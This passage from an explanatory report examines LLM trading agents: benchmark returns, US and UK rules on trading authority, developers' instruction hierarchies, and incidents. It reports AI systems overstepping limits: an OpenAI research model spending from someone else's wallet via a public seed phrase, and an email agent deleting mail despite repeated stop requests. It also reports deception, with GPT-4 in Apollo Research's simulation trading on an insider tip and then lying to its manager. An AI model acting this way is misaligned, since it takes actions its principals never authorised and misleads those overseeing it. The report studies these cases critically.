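The six models were small or mid-sized and had no tools, long-term memory or private data. An agent might do better if it had a better source of information or traded small companies, whose share prices adjust to news more slowly.

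### Tests with better results

Three tests from 2025 look more favourable. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had 13 models trade 20 large American stocks over 82 trading days, from March to June 2025. Buying all 20 in equal amounts and holding them returned 0.4%. Eight models beat that, and the best returned 2.5%. The paper reports in its results section that most models outperformed this baseline, but in its abstract that most struggled to beat it.

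The test left out trading costs, which matter more when the lead is only a point or two. In two other windows, every model trailed buy-and-hold when the market fell and beat it when the market rose. Holding cash would produce the opposite pattern, so the agents' choices may have hurt them in the downturn. However, StockBench does not separate the effect of how much the agents invested from the effect of which stocks they picked.

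Chen and colleagues averaged three runs of each model. Returns varied too much between runs for one to be enough. Kimi-K2 returned 1.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. Without news it returned 1.4%, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that news helped, but a half-point drop is well within the normal variation between runs.

LiveTradeBench tests models in real time, so they can't see news early or remember how prices moved. From August to October 2025, Yu and colleagues gave 21 models live prices and news and simulated their trades, without fees, for 50 trading days. All 21 made money on American stocks, gaining between 1.8% and 6.3%. A rising market is the obvious explanation, but the results table includes no index for comparison. On Polymarket, a prediction market, 17 of them lost money, and the worst lost 58%.

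Yu and colleagues tested whether the agents were guessing at random by recalculating each agent's returns as if it had taken its positions several days late. They reasoned that a delay should hurt returns only if the decisions contained timely information. On Polymarket, delay reduced returns by about 2%. For stocks, a two-day delay increased returns by 0.03%. The test therefore gives some evidence of timely decisions on Polymarket, where most agents lost money anyway, and very little for stocks.

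*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) draws the most favourable conclusion, that agents consistently beat buy-and-hold, but its own results don't support it. Its live test, Agent Market Arena, ran four agent designs on five models each through August and September 2025, trading two stocks and two cryptocurrencies. Tesla shares rose 46.88% in those two months, while the best agent made 40.83%. Only two of the 20 combinations of design and model beat holding Bitcoin.

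Some agents did much better than the asset they traded. A design called HedgeFundAgent made 39.66% on the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which rose 18.56%, and 23.70% on the drug company BioMarin, which fell. It also lost 29.15% on Tesla. Its results were identical under all five models, so they amount to a single track record. Qian and colleagues infer that an agent's design matters more than its model. That may be right, but the test covered only four assets over one two-month period.

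| Test | Early news | Memory | Exposure | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rta-bench-1 | Timed releases and a leak check | Measured | Regression on four factors | Three markets, up to three seeds, random comparison trades |
| StockBench | News search limited by time | Period chosen to follow training | Comparison with buy-and-hold | Three runs averaged |
| LiveTradeBench | Impossible, as trading is live | Impossible | No benchmark in the results | One live period |
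| Agent Market Arena | Impossible | Impossible | Comparison with buy-and-hold | One live period |

Live trading completely rules out the first two problems, which no backtest can do. But nobody can rerun the same trading days, so a live test needs a long period or many independent bets to rule out luck. Even if an agent beats buy-and-hold, market exposure might explain the result, since the agent may have held more of whatever went up.

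### Live results from 2026

Agents have done worse in newer live tests. Fayaz and colleagues ran 200 agents from four model families in the first seven trading days of October 2026. Together, the 200 accounts gained 0.62% while SPY gained 1.86%, and 35 of the accounts beat SPY. Many agents had kept part of their money out of the market, so the researchers also compared each account with one that had the same amount invested in SPY. Measured from the first day's close, only 27 accounts did better than their SPY equivalent.

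The accounts made a combined profit of about $124,000, of which their SPY holdings contributed about $125,000. The investments the agents chose themselves lost about $1,000 overall. Large gains on energy stocks offset large losses on chipmakers, and in a different week energy could easily have lost money and chipmakers gained. These results show no sign of skill, though seven days is too short to rule it out.

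A longer record comes from DXRG, a company that builds trading agents. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), Barton, Constantakis and colleagues at the company report on two groups of agents and find no ability to predict price direction in either. The result is more believable because it is unwelcome to the company.

In the first group, 3,505 accounts traded customers' real money in memecoins (joke cryptocurrencies with very volatile prices) for three weeks in early 2026. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, and 16% of accounts made a profit. The second group traded contracts on cryptocurrency and other prices from June to August, mostly with simulated money. Over four days in August, its agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for ordinary traders on the same exchange. The agents' 353 trades were not independent trials, because they all fell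 within those few days and most were bets on rising prices. The losses over the whole summer are harder to dismiss, since they reached $217,000 by late July and would still have been $148,000 without fees.

Not all of that money went on bad forecasts. Barton and colleagues found that 43% of positions were at least 3% ahead at some point within a day of opening, but nearly half of those still closed at a loss. The agents had often been right about the direction for a while and then failed to sell. They also borrowed just as heavily in wild markets as in calm ones, with a median of five times the money they put in. A fixed rule for closing positions would have improved the average result by 39 basis points, without any better predictions. (Limits on position size address the borrowing.)

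### Correct facts and losing trades

Unlike a factual claim, a forecast can be checked only once the outcome is known. Factual and forecasting errors are also less closely related than the 20-cent misreading might suggest.

In one of Wang's experiments, agents received each company's headlines under another company's name, so almost all the news they read about a stock was false. Their returns were 2.2 points lower on average (interval −5.3 to +1.1), and their individual decisions were no worse. The swap did little measurable harm because the correct headlines had done little to help the agents predict prices. Even with perfect facts, an agent may forecast no better than chance, but a misreading can still ruin a decision that depends on it, as the misread valuation did in the running example.

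Suppose the client's agent reads the report correctly, notes a real 20-cent surprise and gives the shares a 90% chance of beating the market over the next week. If shares in that position beat the market only 55% of the time, the forecast is bad, even though every input is true and the shares may well go up. If the agent says 55% and the shares fall, the client loses money although the forecast was good.

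## What counts as permission to trade or to advise

Courts and regulators had rules about who may trade for whom long before language models could place orders. Under those rules, it is fairly clear that the agent lacked permission to buy 50 shares for a client who had asked it to watch a stock and suggest trades, but much less clear who pays for the mistake.

### The five parts of a permission

A complete permission specifies who grants it, who receives it, which effect it covers, what limits apply, and when it expires. The table compares the client's request with a standing instruction like the sample on Robinhood's help page.

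| | "Watch this stock and suggest trades" | "Buy $100 of this stock every time it falls 2% in a day" |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | The client | The client |
| To whom | The connected agent | The connected agent |
| Effect | Recommendations | Purchases |
| Limits | One stock | One stock, $100 at a time, only after a 2% fall |
| Until when | Not stated | Not stated |

The standing instruction and the client's request both leave gaps. The instruction has no overall cap, so an agent following it would spend $3,000 if the stock had 30 such days. The request has no end date, but it asks for suggestions, so it doesn't permit the agent to make a purchase. When the wording doesn't settle a question, somebody has to decide what the client meant, and agency law has tests for that.

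### Express, implied and apparent authority

Agency law covers people who act on someone else's behalf, such as a broker buying shares for a customer. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarizes American agency law. Courts often follow it, though it is not binding because its publisher, the American Law Institute, is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors.

An agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes that the principal wants the action done, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. The authority is express if the principal put it into words. It is implied if the action is a necessary or usual part of the job, or follows from a reasonable reading of the instructions. A client who tells a broker to buy 50 shares implicitly lets the broker choose the trading venue. A client who asks for suggestions implicitly lets the agent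 look up prices and read the earnings release. But the request does not imply authority to buy, because the agent can make a suggestion without buying anything.

Apparent authority protects a third party when the principal's own words or conduct led that party to reasonably believe that an agent had authority. In the running example, the client connected the agent to the account and chose the setting that lets it trade without confirmation. The broker received a properly formed order through that connection and could not see the message asking for suggestions. The client would probably have to pay for the shares, even though the agent had no actual authority to buy them.

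The client's message is better evidence of the agent's authority than the setting, because the message describes what the client wanted, while the setting only determines whether an order needs confirmation. If the client had written nothing, the setting could reasonably be read as permission to buy.

Permission to trade and permission to advise must both come from the principal. The analyst who wrote "we would be buyers at this level" could not give the agent permission to buy, and the agent could not give itself permission by writing a plan.

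Actual authority ends when the principal revokes it or an agreed term expires. It also ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should realize the principal would no longer agree to the action. For example, an agent with a month-old instruction to buy a company's shares would have to consider whether the principal would still agree to the purchase if the company had since lost its main customer.

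A comment in the *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, incapable of being an agent in the legal sense. On that view, an order from the client's software is the client's order, and the client still has to pay. A program also owes no legal duties and has no money, so anyone seeking compensation has to claim against a person or a firm. The tests for authority can still be used to describe what a program was allowed to do.

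### Discretion over a customer's account

American brokers work under more exact rules. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), writes many of them. A broker has discretion if it can decide what to trade in a customer's account without asking first. Under FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, the customer must first authorize this in writing and name one or more individuals to exercise the discretion. The firm must also accept the account in writing, promptly approve each discretionary order in writing, and review the account often for trading that is excessive given the customer's resources.

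A customer's spoken agreement isn't enough permission for a broker to trade, and the law-firm article *Exercising Discretion* warns that brokers who rely on it can face penalties.

The rule has a narrow exception for time and price. If a customer orders a definite amount of a specified security, the broker doesn't need written authorization to choose when to buy and at what price. For ordinary customers, this discretion ends at the close of the business day unless they have signed and dated a written instruction extending it. The exception covers "Buy 50 shares today, whenever the price looks best" but not "Buy some if the earnings look good", because the second order leaves the amount to the broker.

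Rule 3260 binds brokerage firms and their registered representatives. A customer who connects an outside agent has not given discretion to either, so the rule probably does not apply. It is more likely to apply to a product such as Interactive Brokers' Autonomous Trading, where the broker offers the AI that places the orders. The rule's wording suits such a product poorly, because an AI is not an "individual" and written approval of every order would undo much of the benefit of automation. The rule, which FINRA last amended in 2019, does not mention software.

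### Recommendations and public statements

Recommending a trade requires no authority over the account, because the customer still decides whether to make it. But under the SEC's *Regulation best interest* (eCFR), a broker who recommends a securities transaction to a retail customer must act in that customer's best interest "at the time the recommendation is made".

The rule's care obligation has three parts. The broker must understand the investment well enough to have a reasonable basis for believing it could suit at least some retail customers. The broker must also have a reasonable basis for believing the recommendation is in this particular customer's best interest, given facts such as age, finances, goals and tolerance for risk. Third, a series of recommended trades must not be excessive as a whole, even if each trade looks sensible alone. An agent that suggests trades around the clock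 could easily fail the third requirement.

The rule does not define "recommendation". Regulators look at whether a message could reasonably be seen as a call to act and how closely it is tailored to the individual, so the general note about risk in Tang and colleagues' example could become personal advice once it appeared next to a customer's portfolio.

FINRA's Rule 2210 covers what brokers tell the public. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) summarizes the rule's main standards, which require communications to be fair and balanced and prohibit false, exaggerated or misleading claims. A "registered principal" (a licensed supervisor, not the principal in agency law) must approve retail communications before the firm uses them. Firms have more freedom in how they review correspondence, defined as messages that reach 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days.

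Rule 2210 also bars brokers, with some exceptions, from predicting or projecting performance. FINRA (2026), which proposes relaxing the ban, says its purpose is to protect investors who may not be able to judge the risks. A broker's chatbot that promises a 10% return can therefore break the rule even if the investment later earns 10%.

FINRA's revised proposal would let firms show projected performance and targeted returns under strict conditions. According to *FINRA Amends Its Proposal to Allow Projected Performance in Communications*, firms would have to keep records of the source of each projection, and the SEC was taking comments until 28 July 2026. A firm relying on a language model would then need to record the source of the model's number as well as the number itself.

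### Automatic limits on orders

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, also requires brokers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system to check orders before they reach the market. According to *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010), the brokers' controls must block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, appear to be erroneous, or involve securities the customer may not trade. The controls must also restrict use of the trading systems to authorized persons.

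*Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains how SEC staff interpret the rule. The checks apply to every order, whether a trader typed it or a computer generated it. An order can look erroneous because its price or size is out of range or it duplicates another. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of the checks, so a customer's agent cannot loosen them.

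These checks would not have stopped the purchase in the running example. Fifty shares at $84.10 cost $4,205, and the client had the money. The price was normal, the order was not a duplicate, and the stock was not restricted. The rule limits the financial danger to brokers and markets, and its credit limits don't record what each customer has asked for. The limits don't always apply to individual customers. If a retail broker sends its orders through another firm, the SEC staff treat the retail broker as the customer for whom that firm sets a credit limit.

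Firms also fail to apply the rule properly. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of its examiners' findings, lists among the problems brokers with no reasonable pre-trade order limits or credit thresholds.

The European Union has a similar requirement in MiFID II, its main law on investment services. According to Markets Media's *Market Access Rule*, a firm that gives clients direct electronic access to a trading venue must monitor their trading and stop them from exceeding pre-set trading and credit thresholds. These limits can also miss an order the client didn't want, because the order may still be small, affordable and correctly priced.

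A limit set by the customer is closer to permission. Finder reports that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, built its agent tool around strict user-set limits on trade size and spending. But an unwanted purchase within those limits would still go through.

### Unauthorized, unsuitable or merely unlucky

Suppose a human broker bought the 50 shares and the price has fallen from $84.10 to $75, so the client has lost $455. How much the client can recover depends on how the purchase came about.

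If the client never agreed to the trade, it was unauthorized. The client can reject it and ask for the $455 back, which would restore the position they would have been in without the trade. The broker's reasons for buying do not matter, even if they were good.

Suppose instead that the broker recommended the shares and the client said yes. The client authorized the purchase, but the recommendation may have been unsuitable, for example because the broker knew the client needed the money for a house deposit the next month. The claim now depends on what the broker knew and how carefully it chose the shares.

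A client who loses money on a recommendation normally has no claim if it suited the client and the broker had a reasonable basis for it. Like the definition of a forecasting error, the legal test is based on what was known at the time of the decision, but it does not require calibrated probabilities. A broker can meet it with a carefully researched opinion. Agents have predicted prices poorly in recent tests, so a broker would have trouble defending a recommendation based only on an agent's price forecast.

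Suppose the shares had risen to $90, a gain of $295. The trade would still be unauthorized. Under the *Restatement*, an agent has a duty to act only within its actual authority. Only the client can decide whether to ratify the trade, meaning approve it afterwards, and keep the gain. To ratify it, the client must know the important facts and accept the whole transaction. If the client learns of the trade and waits silently to see whether the price goes up, a court may treat the silence as approval.

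A client who made $295 has no loss to recover and little reason to sue. Regulators can still act, and Rule 3260 lists no exception for profitable trades.

*When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion article on the blog of the professional body CFA Institute, describes a 2025 case in which a researcher at the hedge fund firm Two Sigma had modified live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight. The firm paid $90 million to settle SEC charges. The changes had made some clients hundreds of millions of dollars and cost others about $165 million, which the firm repaid. The gains did not excuse the breach. Because the researcher changed the models that decided on trades, a single unapproved change could affect many later orders.

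The article concludes that responsibility for automated trading moves from the individual trade to the design of the system. Risk officers then have to ask what the system is permitted to do tomorrow, and investment committees have to decide where autonomy is acceptable and how to control it. This suits a firm that has both, but a retail client has neither and may set an agent's permissions in a few sentences typed on a phone.

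### Regulators on AI agents

FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) covers hallucinations in one list of risks and, in another, the risk that agents may act beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority". It also lists acting without human approval as a separate risk, which makes sense because an agent with a valid mandate can trade without approval and stay within its permission.

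The phrase "actual or intended" covers two kinds of error. An agent can exceed what the user's words allowed, as in the running example, or it can follow the words and do something the user plainly did not mean. For example, a client who writes "sell everything that's down" after a bad week for technology shares may have forgotten a bond fund that has been slightly below its purchase price for years.

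The report's advice on agents is mild. It says firms "may wish to consider" where to involve people, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict them. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) gives a stronger reading, saying the report makes clear that a firm's duties shift materially once its AI can act as well as write. FINRA may be moving in that direction, but its report presents the existing rules as technologically neutral and adds no new ones. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) reported that FINRA asked firms in January 2026 how they were approaching agents, which suggests that FINRA had not settled its own approach.

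In a letter dated 23 June 2026, seven House Democrats asked the SEC's chairman 13 questions about the law and the risks of AI agents (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses an outside agent, when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and what liability developers have. They also asked whether the SEC had assessed the risk that agents could act on hallucinated, outdated or manipulated information, including prompt injection, which is text planted to make an agent follow the planter's instructions.

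The letter is mainly about bad information and legal responsibility. One question mentions trade approval procedures, but none is about what should count as a customer's permission. The SEC could answer all 13 questions without settling whether "watch this stock" allows a purchase. The lawmakers requested replies by 31 July, but the blogger elmerdata.ai had found no public response by 13 August (*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, 2026).

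November guidance from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, addresses permission more directly. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026) sets out what the regulator expects of firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), a firm whose customers use agents should work out how to tell that it is dealing with one, what consents are in place and what the agent is allowed to do. Applied literally, this would require the broker in the running example to know more than that the agent had a working connection.

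The regulator's separate advice to consumers describes several ways to grant authority, such as approving each transaction or letting the agent operate within preset limits, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). Under the guidance, regulated firms also remain responsible for AI systems they buy from outside suppliers, so a firm that offers an agent cannot pass its duties to the developer.

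### Who bears the loss

Brokers' current terms put the loss on the customer. Robinhood's disclosures, as Finder reports them, make customers assume all risk for an agent's trades, and the company does not control, supervise or audit the outside agents they connect. Webull provides its tools "as is" and makes customers solely responsible for checking order details, while Public and SoFi have terms to similar effect, Finder found. (Finder earns money from companies whose products it features, but that would give it little reason to make their terms sound harsher.)

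Such terms do not distinguish between a bad forecast and a purchase nobody requested. The client with 50 unwanted shares bears the loss in either case, unless a legal duty overrides the contract. American securities law voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Securities Exchange Act or the rules made under it. A broker therefore cannot use its terms to escape Regulation Best Interest where that rule applies. But Foster and Sherman most need an answer for cases where the recommendation came from an outside agent, because the broker may then never have made one, and the duty may not apply at all.

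A client might also bring a claim against the model's developer, arguing that the model was defective because it bought when asked for suggestions. But the claim would have to overcome the developer's terms and the fact that the client switched off confirmation.

### Developers' rules on whose instructions count

Companies that build language models publish their own rules about authority and train their models to follow them. A trained model can still break these rules, and testing is needed to measure how often agents do so.

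OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions in a chain of command. In the 2025 editions, OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by instructions from the developer of an application and then the user. Tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information unless someone higher in the chain has delegated authority to that source. The model's own earlier messages have no authority either.

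Under these rules, neither the analyst's remark nor the agent's note "plan: buy on a strong report" could justify the purchase. But if a client wrote "follow the trades in this newsletter", the newsletter's picks would count as instructions.

The Model Spec also covers long tasks that a model carries out largely alone. The user and the model should share an understanding of which goals the model may pursue, what side effects and costs are acceptable, and when it must stop to ask. They should also set a point at which work ends unless someone renews it, which would supply the end date missing from both instructions in the table above.

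The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models calls those whose instructions Claude should give weight to "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. Documents, search results and tool outputs are not principals, and Claude should treat instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email containing instructions, for example, Claude should take into account that the email contains them but should not simply obey them.

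Under the constitution, if another AI agent passes along an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved, and check consequential approvals against other information. In a trading system with several roles, the trader model should therefore verify a manager model's message that "the client has approved the purchase." A bare "buy" is harder to judge, because one model can legitimately direct another and the trader model may have no way to see that the client asked only for suggestions.

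Neither document gives special rank to the owner of a brokerage account. A broker that builds an application on one of these models is the developer or operator, and the client is usually the user. If the broker's instructions allow the model to place orders and the client asks for suggestions, the model has to recognize that the client has not asked for a purchase.

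## Are accuracy and permission separate questions?

If a client asks for suggestions and the agent buys 50 shares, the client can object to the purchase even if the agent read the earnings report correctly. Accuracy and permission are separate in that example, but they are harder to separate when the client has told the agent in advance to trade on good news, or when the agent has lost part of what the client told it.

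### The argument

1. Evidence about a company or its share price makes claims about them more or less probable.
2. Permission to cause an effect comes from a grant by someone entitled to give it.
3. Evidence that a purchase would make money is not such a grant.
4. So no improvement in the evidence can, by itself, turn a purchase the client did not permit into one the client did.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Suppose the agent knew for certain that the shares, now at $84.10, would reach $90 within a week. The client might still refuse to buy them, perhaps because the money is for this week's rent or because the client's employer forbids its staff to own the stock. If a reliable forecast were enough to permit a purchase, clients could never refuse a trade that was going to make money, and any stranger with an equally good forecast would also have permission to trade in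 the client's account.

Tang and colleagues built their control for financial agents on the same assumption. It checks whether an action is authorized, which they say is still a question after checks on facts and predictions have succeeded. It does not assess whether a strategy is profitable.

Even if accuracy and permission are separate questions, the failures may be related. A carelessly built agent may well both misread reports and exceed its permission, and one failure can cause another.

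### Eight versions of one purchase

Suppose the 20-cent earnings surprise was real, and the public evidence gave the shares about a 55% chance of beating the market over the next week. In the table, the sound forecast is 55% and the poor one is 90%. The factual error is an agent's false claim that the company also raised its dividend. The client either permitted the purchase by writing "buy 50 shares if you like the report" or asked only for suggestions.

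| Facts | Forecast | Purchase | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | Permitted | Nothing. If the price falls, the client was unlucky. |
| Right | Poor | Permitted | Forecasting error. The agent was far too confident. |
| Wrong | Sound | Permitted | Factual error. The client now believes in a dividend increase that never happened, although the forecast did not depend on it. |
| Wrong | Poor | Permitted | Factual and forecasting errors. The false dividend may be one reason for the 90%. |
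| Right | Sound | Not permitted | Overreach. The agent had good reasons to suggest the purchase and no permission to make it. |
| Right | Poor | Not permitted | Overreach and forecasting error. A better forecast might have put the agent off buying, but could not have permitted it to buy. |
| Wrong | Sound | Not permitted | Overreach and factual error. Correcting the dividend would leave the purchase unauthorized. |
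| Wrong | Poor | Not permitted | All three. Correcting the facts and the forecast would still leave overreach. |

The table leaves out later price changes because any of the eight purchases could make or lose money. Agents that have their facts wrong probably often make sound forecasts, though the combination may look contrived. For instance, Wang's trading agents made choices that were no worse when they read headlines about the wrong companies.

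### A mandate to buy when the signal fires

Many clients do not want to approve every trade. Customers of SoFi's Composer service set trading rules in advance and can test them on past prices before turning them on, according to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026). A client might tell an agent, "Buy 50 shares if earnings, excluding one-off gains, beat the analysts' forecast by at least 10 cents." If earnings then beat the forecast by 20 cents, the agent may buy without asking, so the signal seems to be enough to permit the trade.

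But the signal only met a condition the client had set. Another client's agent could read the same report and reach the same conclusion but have no permission to buy, because its client never sent such a message.

The objection is partly right. Under this mandate, the agent's permission to buy depends on a fact about earnings, so a factual error can lead it to exceed that permission. If the $1.30 included the 20-cent gain on an office building, earnings without it only matched the forecast. An agent that overlooked the gain would classify the purchase as permitted and buy outside its mandate.

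Whether a misreading affects the agent's permission depends on the wording of the instruction. The 10-cent condition refers to the company's results, while "Buy 50 shares if you like the report" refers to the agent's opinion. Under the second instruction, an agent that likes the report because it overlooked the building still has permission to buy, though the client can complain that it was careless.

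A mandate can also depend on a forecast, as in "buy when you put the chance of a rise above 70%." An agent that says 90% when it should say 55% will buy with permission, even though the client wrote the condition to prevent such purchases. Such a mandate relies on the agent's forecasts being well calibrated.

### Permission as a fact

If an agent wrongly believes that its client told it to buy, it has made a factual error about the past. Perhaps mistaking information for permission is therefore only a factual error about what the client authorized.

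The programmer Simon Willison quotes a user of OpenClaw, software for running personal AI agents, who asked an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that the software replaced the older part of the conversation with a summary, and the instruction was lost. The agent began deleting email and continued while the user told it to stop three times in three minutes.

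The agent had lost track of a prohibition the user had stated. That loss did not give it permission to delete anything, because the user had never told it to. If the agent had checked for permission before deleting, it would have found none and waited.

In other cases, the agent has no false belief about permission. It may know that its principal has forbidden a trade and make it anyway, as GPT-4 did in a simulation described below, or it may buy without forming a view about whether it is allowed to.

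Permission also differs from other facts because a client can create it by writing "you may buy 50 shares", whereas writing that a company earned $1.30 a share doesn't make it true. Someone could therefore check every sentence of an agent's analysis against the earnings release, find no mistakes, and still not know whether the client wanted the shares.

The objection therefore shows that the failures can overlap. An agent that wrongly believes the client permitted an action has made a factual error, and it overreaches if it acts on that belief.

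### Implied authority and emergencies

Because some authority is implied, someone defending the 50-share purchase could argue that the client obviously wants to make money, so a good chance of profit is evidence the client would agree to it.

It is some evidence of what the client would say if asked, but the word "suggest" is stronger evidence the other way. The agent could have messaged the client to find out.

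Implied authority also cannot cover what the principal has no right to give. On 26 June 2026 an internal OpenAI research model was building a prototype for cryptocurrency trading on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum whose coins are not meant to have value. Faridi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Research Model Used Public Seed Phrase To Spend From Unauthorized Wallet* that the instructions let the model deploy new smart contracts (programs that run on the network) if it could not find suitable existing ones. Deployment requires a fee, but the instructions did not provide a funded account. The model used a publicly available seed phrase, a list of words that controls a wallet, to spend from a wallet that was not its own.

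Permission to deploy the contracts arguably included permission to pay the fee from money provided for the job. It could not cover spending from somebody else's wallet, because the task-setter had no right to permit that. The wallet's seed phrase was public, which made the spending possible but did not authorize it.

Emergencies are a harder case. Suppose a client puts an AI agent in charge of 1,000 shares in a company, with instructions only about dividends. While the client is in surgery, the company announces that its auditors cannot find most of its cash. American agency law has traditionally let a human agent who cannot reach the principal take reasonable steps to prevent a serious loss, unless the principal has ruled that out. The same principle might permit the AI agent to sell the shares.

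This narrows the distinction between accuracy and permission more than a mandate does, because the client never mentioned selling. The agent's permission depends partly on accuracy, since a careless misreading of the announcement would give it no authority to sell. But it also depends on the client having put the agent in charge of the shares, so a stranger who read the same announcement could not sell them.

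The exception is for preventing losses, so it would not cover the purchase in the running example, where the client stood only to miss a gain. Giving an agent much room to use the exception would also be risky, because an overconfident agent would classify too many situations as emergencies. A client who wants protection can give a written instruction in advance, such as to sell after a 15% fall.

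### Agents that ask too often

An agent that asked before every step would never exceed its permission, but it could still fail its client. Suppose a client buys 50 shares at $84.10 and tells the agent to sell if they fall 15%, to $71.49. When the price falls that far, the agent asks for confirmation instead of selling. The client answers three hours later, when the shares are at $65, and the delay has cost about $325.

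Accuracy and permission are still separate questions here, because the agent had permission it did not use, and a better forecast would not have given it more. But the example shows that a mandate can require an action as well as allow it, so an agent can also breach its instructions by doing too little.

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of research on agent security, propose that an agent should ask only in cases of middling risk. They compare how far the system trusts the agent with how much damage an action could do:

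$$\text{Safety margin ratio} = \frac{T_B \times T_I}{R_P}$$

Here $T_B$ is trust in the agent's beliefs, $T_I$ is trust in its intentions, and $R_P$ is the risk of the action. The system lets the agent act without asking above an upper threshold, blocks the action below a lower threshold, and asks the user to confirm between the two.

This proposal challenges the argument because it makes permission depend partly on how reliable the agent's information is. Suppose the thresholds are 1 and 1.5, both trust scores are 0.9, and the purchase of 50 shares has a risk of 0.4. The ratio is about 2, above both thresholds, so the agent buys without asking, even though the client wanted only suggestions.

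The system could lower its trust in the agent's intentions to 0.3 because the plan departs from the client's request. The ratio would then fall to about 0.7, and the system would block the purchase. But an action nobody allowed can still pass this test if it is small enough. If the agent then planned a smaller purchase with a risk of 0.15, the ratio would be 1.8 and the purchase would go through.

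The ratio would work better as a further test for actions the principal has already permitted. Shi and colleagues focus mainly on attackers who corrupt what an agent believes. If a firm suspects that an agent's information is false, it has good reason to make the agent ask before acting, even when the agent has valid permission.

### GPT-4 and the insider tip

*An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* (Hogg, 2023) describes a simulation that Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, presented at the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023. In the simulation, GPT-4, then a leading model, managed investments for a fictional firm. The user told the model that the firm had been struggling for several quarters. The model then received news of a surprise merger that would raise the share price of the company being bought, along with a warning that management would not be happy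 to discover a trade based on that news.

The model decided that trading would be too risky. The user brought up the merger again, said the announcement was only hours away, and added that an industry downturn could put the firm out of business. The last message was "We're all counting on you." The model then bought the shares. It later lied to its manager, saying it had used market information and internal discussion, and lied again when asked directly.

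The tip was true within the simulation, and the forecast was sound, since the shares of a company being taken over usually jump. But management had warned against the trade, and insider trading is a crime that no employer can authorize. The message "We're all counting on you" made the situation more urgent, but it did not give the agent permission to trade.

The law bans trading on a tip like this one because it is both valuable and secret, so better information does not make permission more likely in such a case. A vague rumour from a public forum would have been much weaker evidence, but the firm could have traded on it legally.

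According to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*, GPT-4 acknowledged that it should not use the tip but used it anyway, deciding that "the risk associated with not acting seems to outweigh the insider trading risk". It probably did not mistake the user's plea for permission. Its stated reasoning treated the ban as a risk to weigh against the firm's survival, so more accurate information about what it was permitted to do would not have helped.

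The researchers told the BBC that the model behaved this way consistently in repeated tests. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said the team had to look for a scenario that produced this behaviour. The simulation therefore showed that a model could do this, but not that it was common.

Researchers still use the scenario, although GPT-4 is long out of date. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a version of it on seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. The agents saw both the tip and a public recommendation to hold the stock, and no prompt told them to trade on the tip. Some agents worked alone. Others worked in teams of three, in which one agent gathered information, one recommended a strategy and one made the decision. Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs, and teams did so in 68.2%. Under the most severe pressure,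 the rates were 41.5% for single agents and 95.6% for teams.

Teams and single agents received the same tip, so better information cannot explain why the teams traded on it nearly twice as often. The rates are a poor guide to how current agents behave in ordinary use, because all seven models are much less capable than the best of late 2026, every run was a simulation, and two of the four sets of instructions pushed the agents towards profit or ruthlessness.

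Onyame and colleagues also trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading. Trading on the tip fell from 35% to 24% of runs for single agents and from 68% to 37% for teams. Training these models to tell the truth therefore also made them more likely to obey a ban, although the two are different things.

### The gift that emptied a wallet

On 22 February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger about $300 worth of a cryptocurrency token and sent its entire holding instead. Its owner, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, explained the loss in the blog post *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash.

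Pash had given the agent a wallet holding $50,000, access to trading systems, and freedom to do "whatever he wanted". Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent made a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged from the agent online. Pash knew and found it amusing.

Then the agent's session crashed because a tool name exceeded a 200-character limit. Pash started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. It learned that it had a habit of giving, but not that it already held about 52 million tokens. Pash told it it was free to carry on as before.

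Soon a stranger asked for 4 SOL (then about $320 in cryptocurrency) to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of its token and only afterwards checked its balance. It saw 52 million tokens, assumed they all came from the new purchase, and sent them.

The size of the loss depends on how one values the tokens. In its post, the agent put the loss at a quarter of a million dollars. The cryptocurrency news site HodlFM calculated a market value of $441,788, close to Pash's $450,000. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the recipient got only about $40,000 by selling them, probably because there were too few buyers for so many tokens at once.

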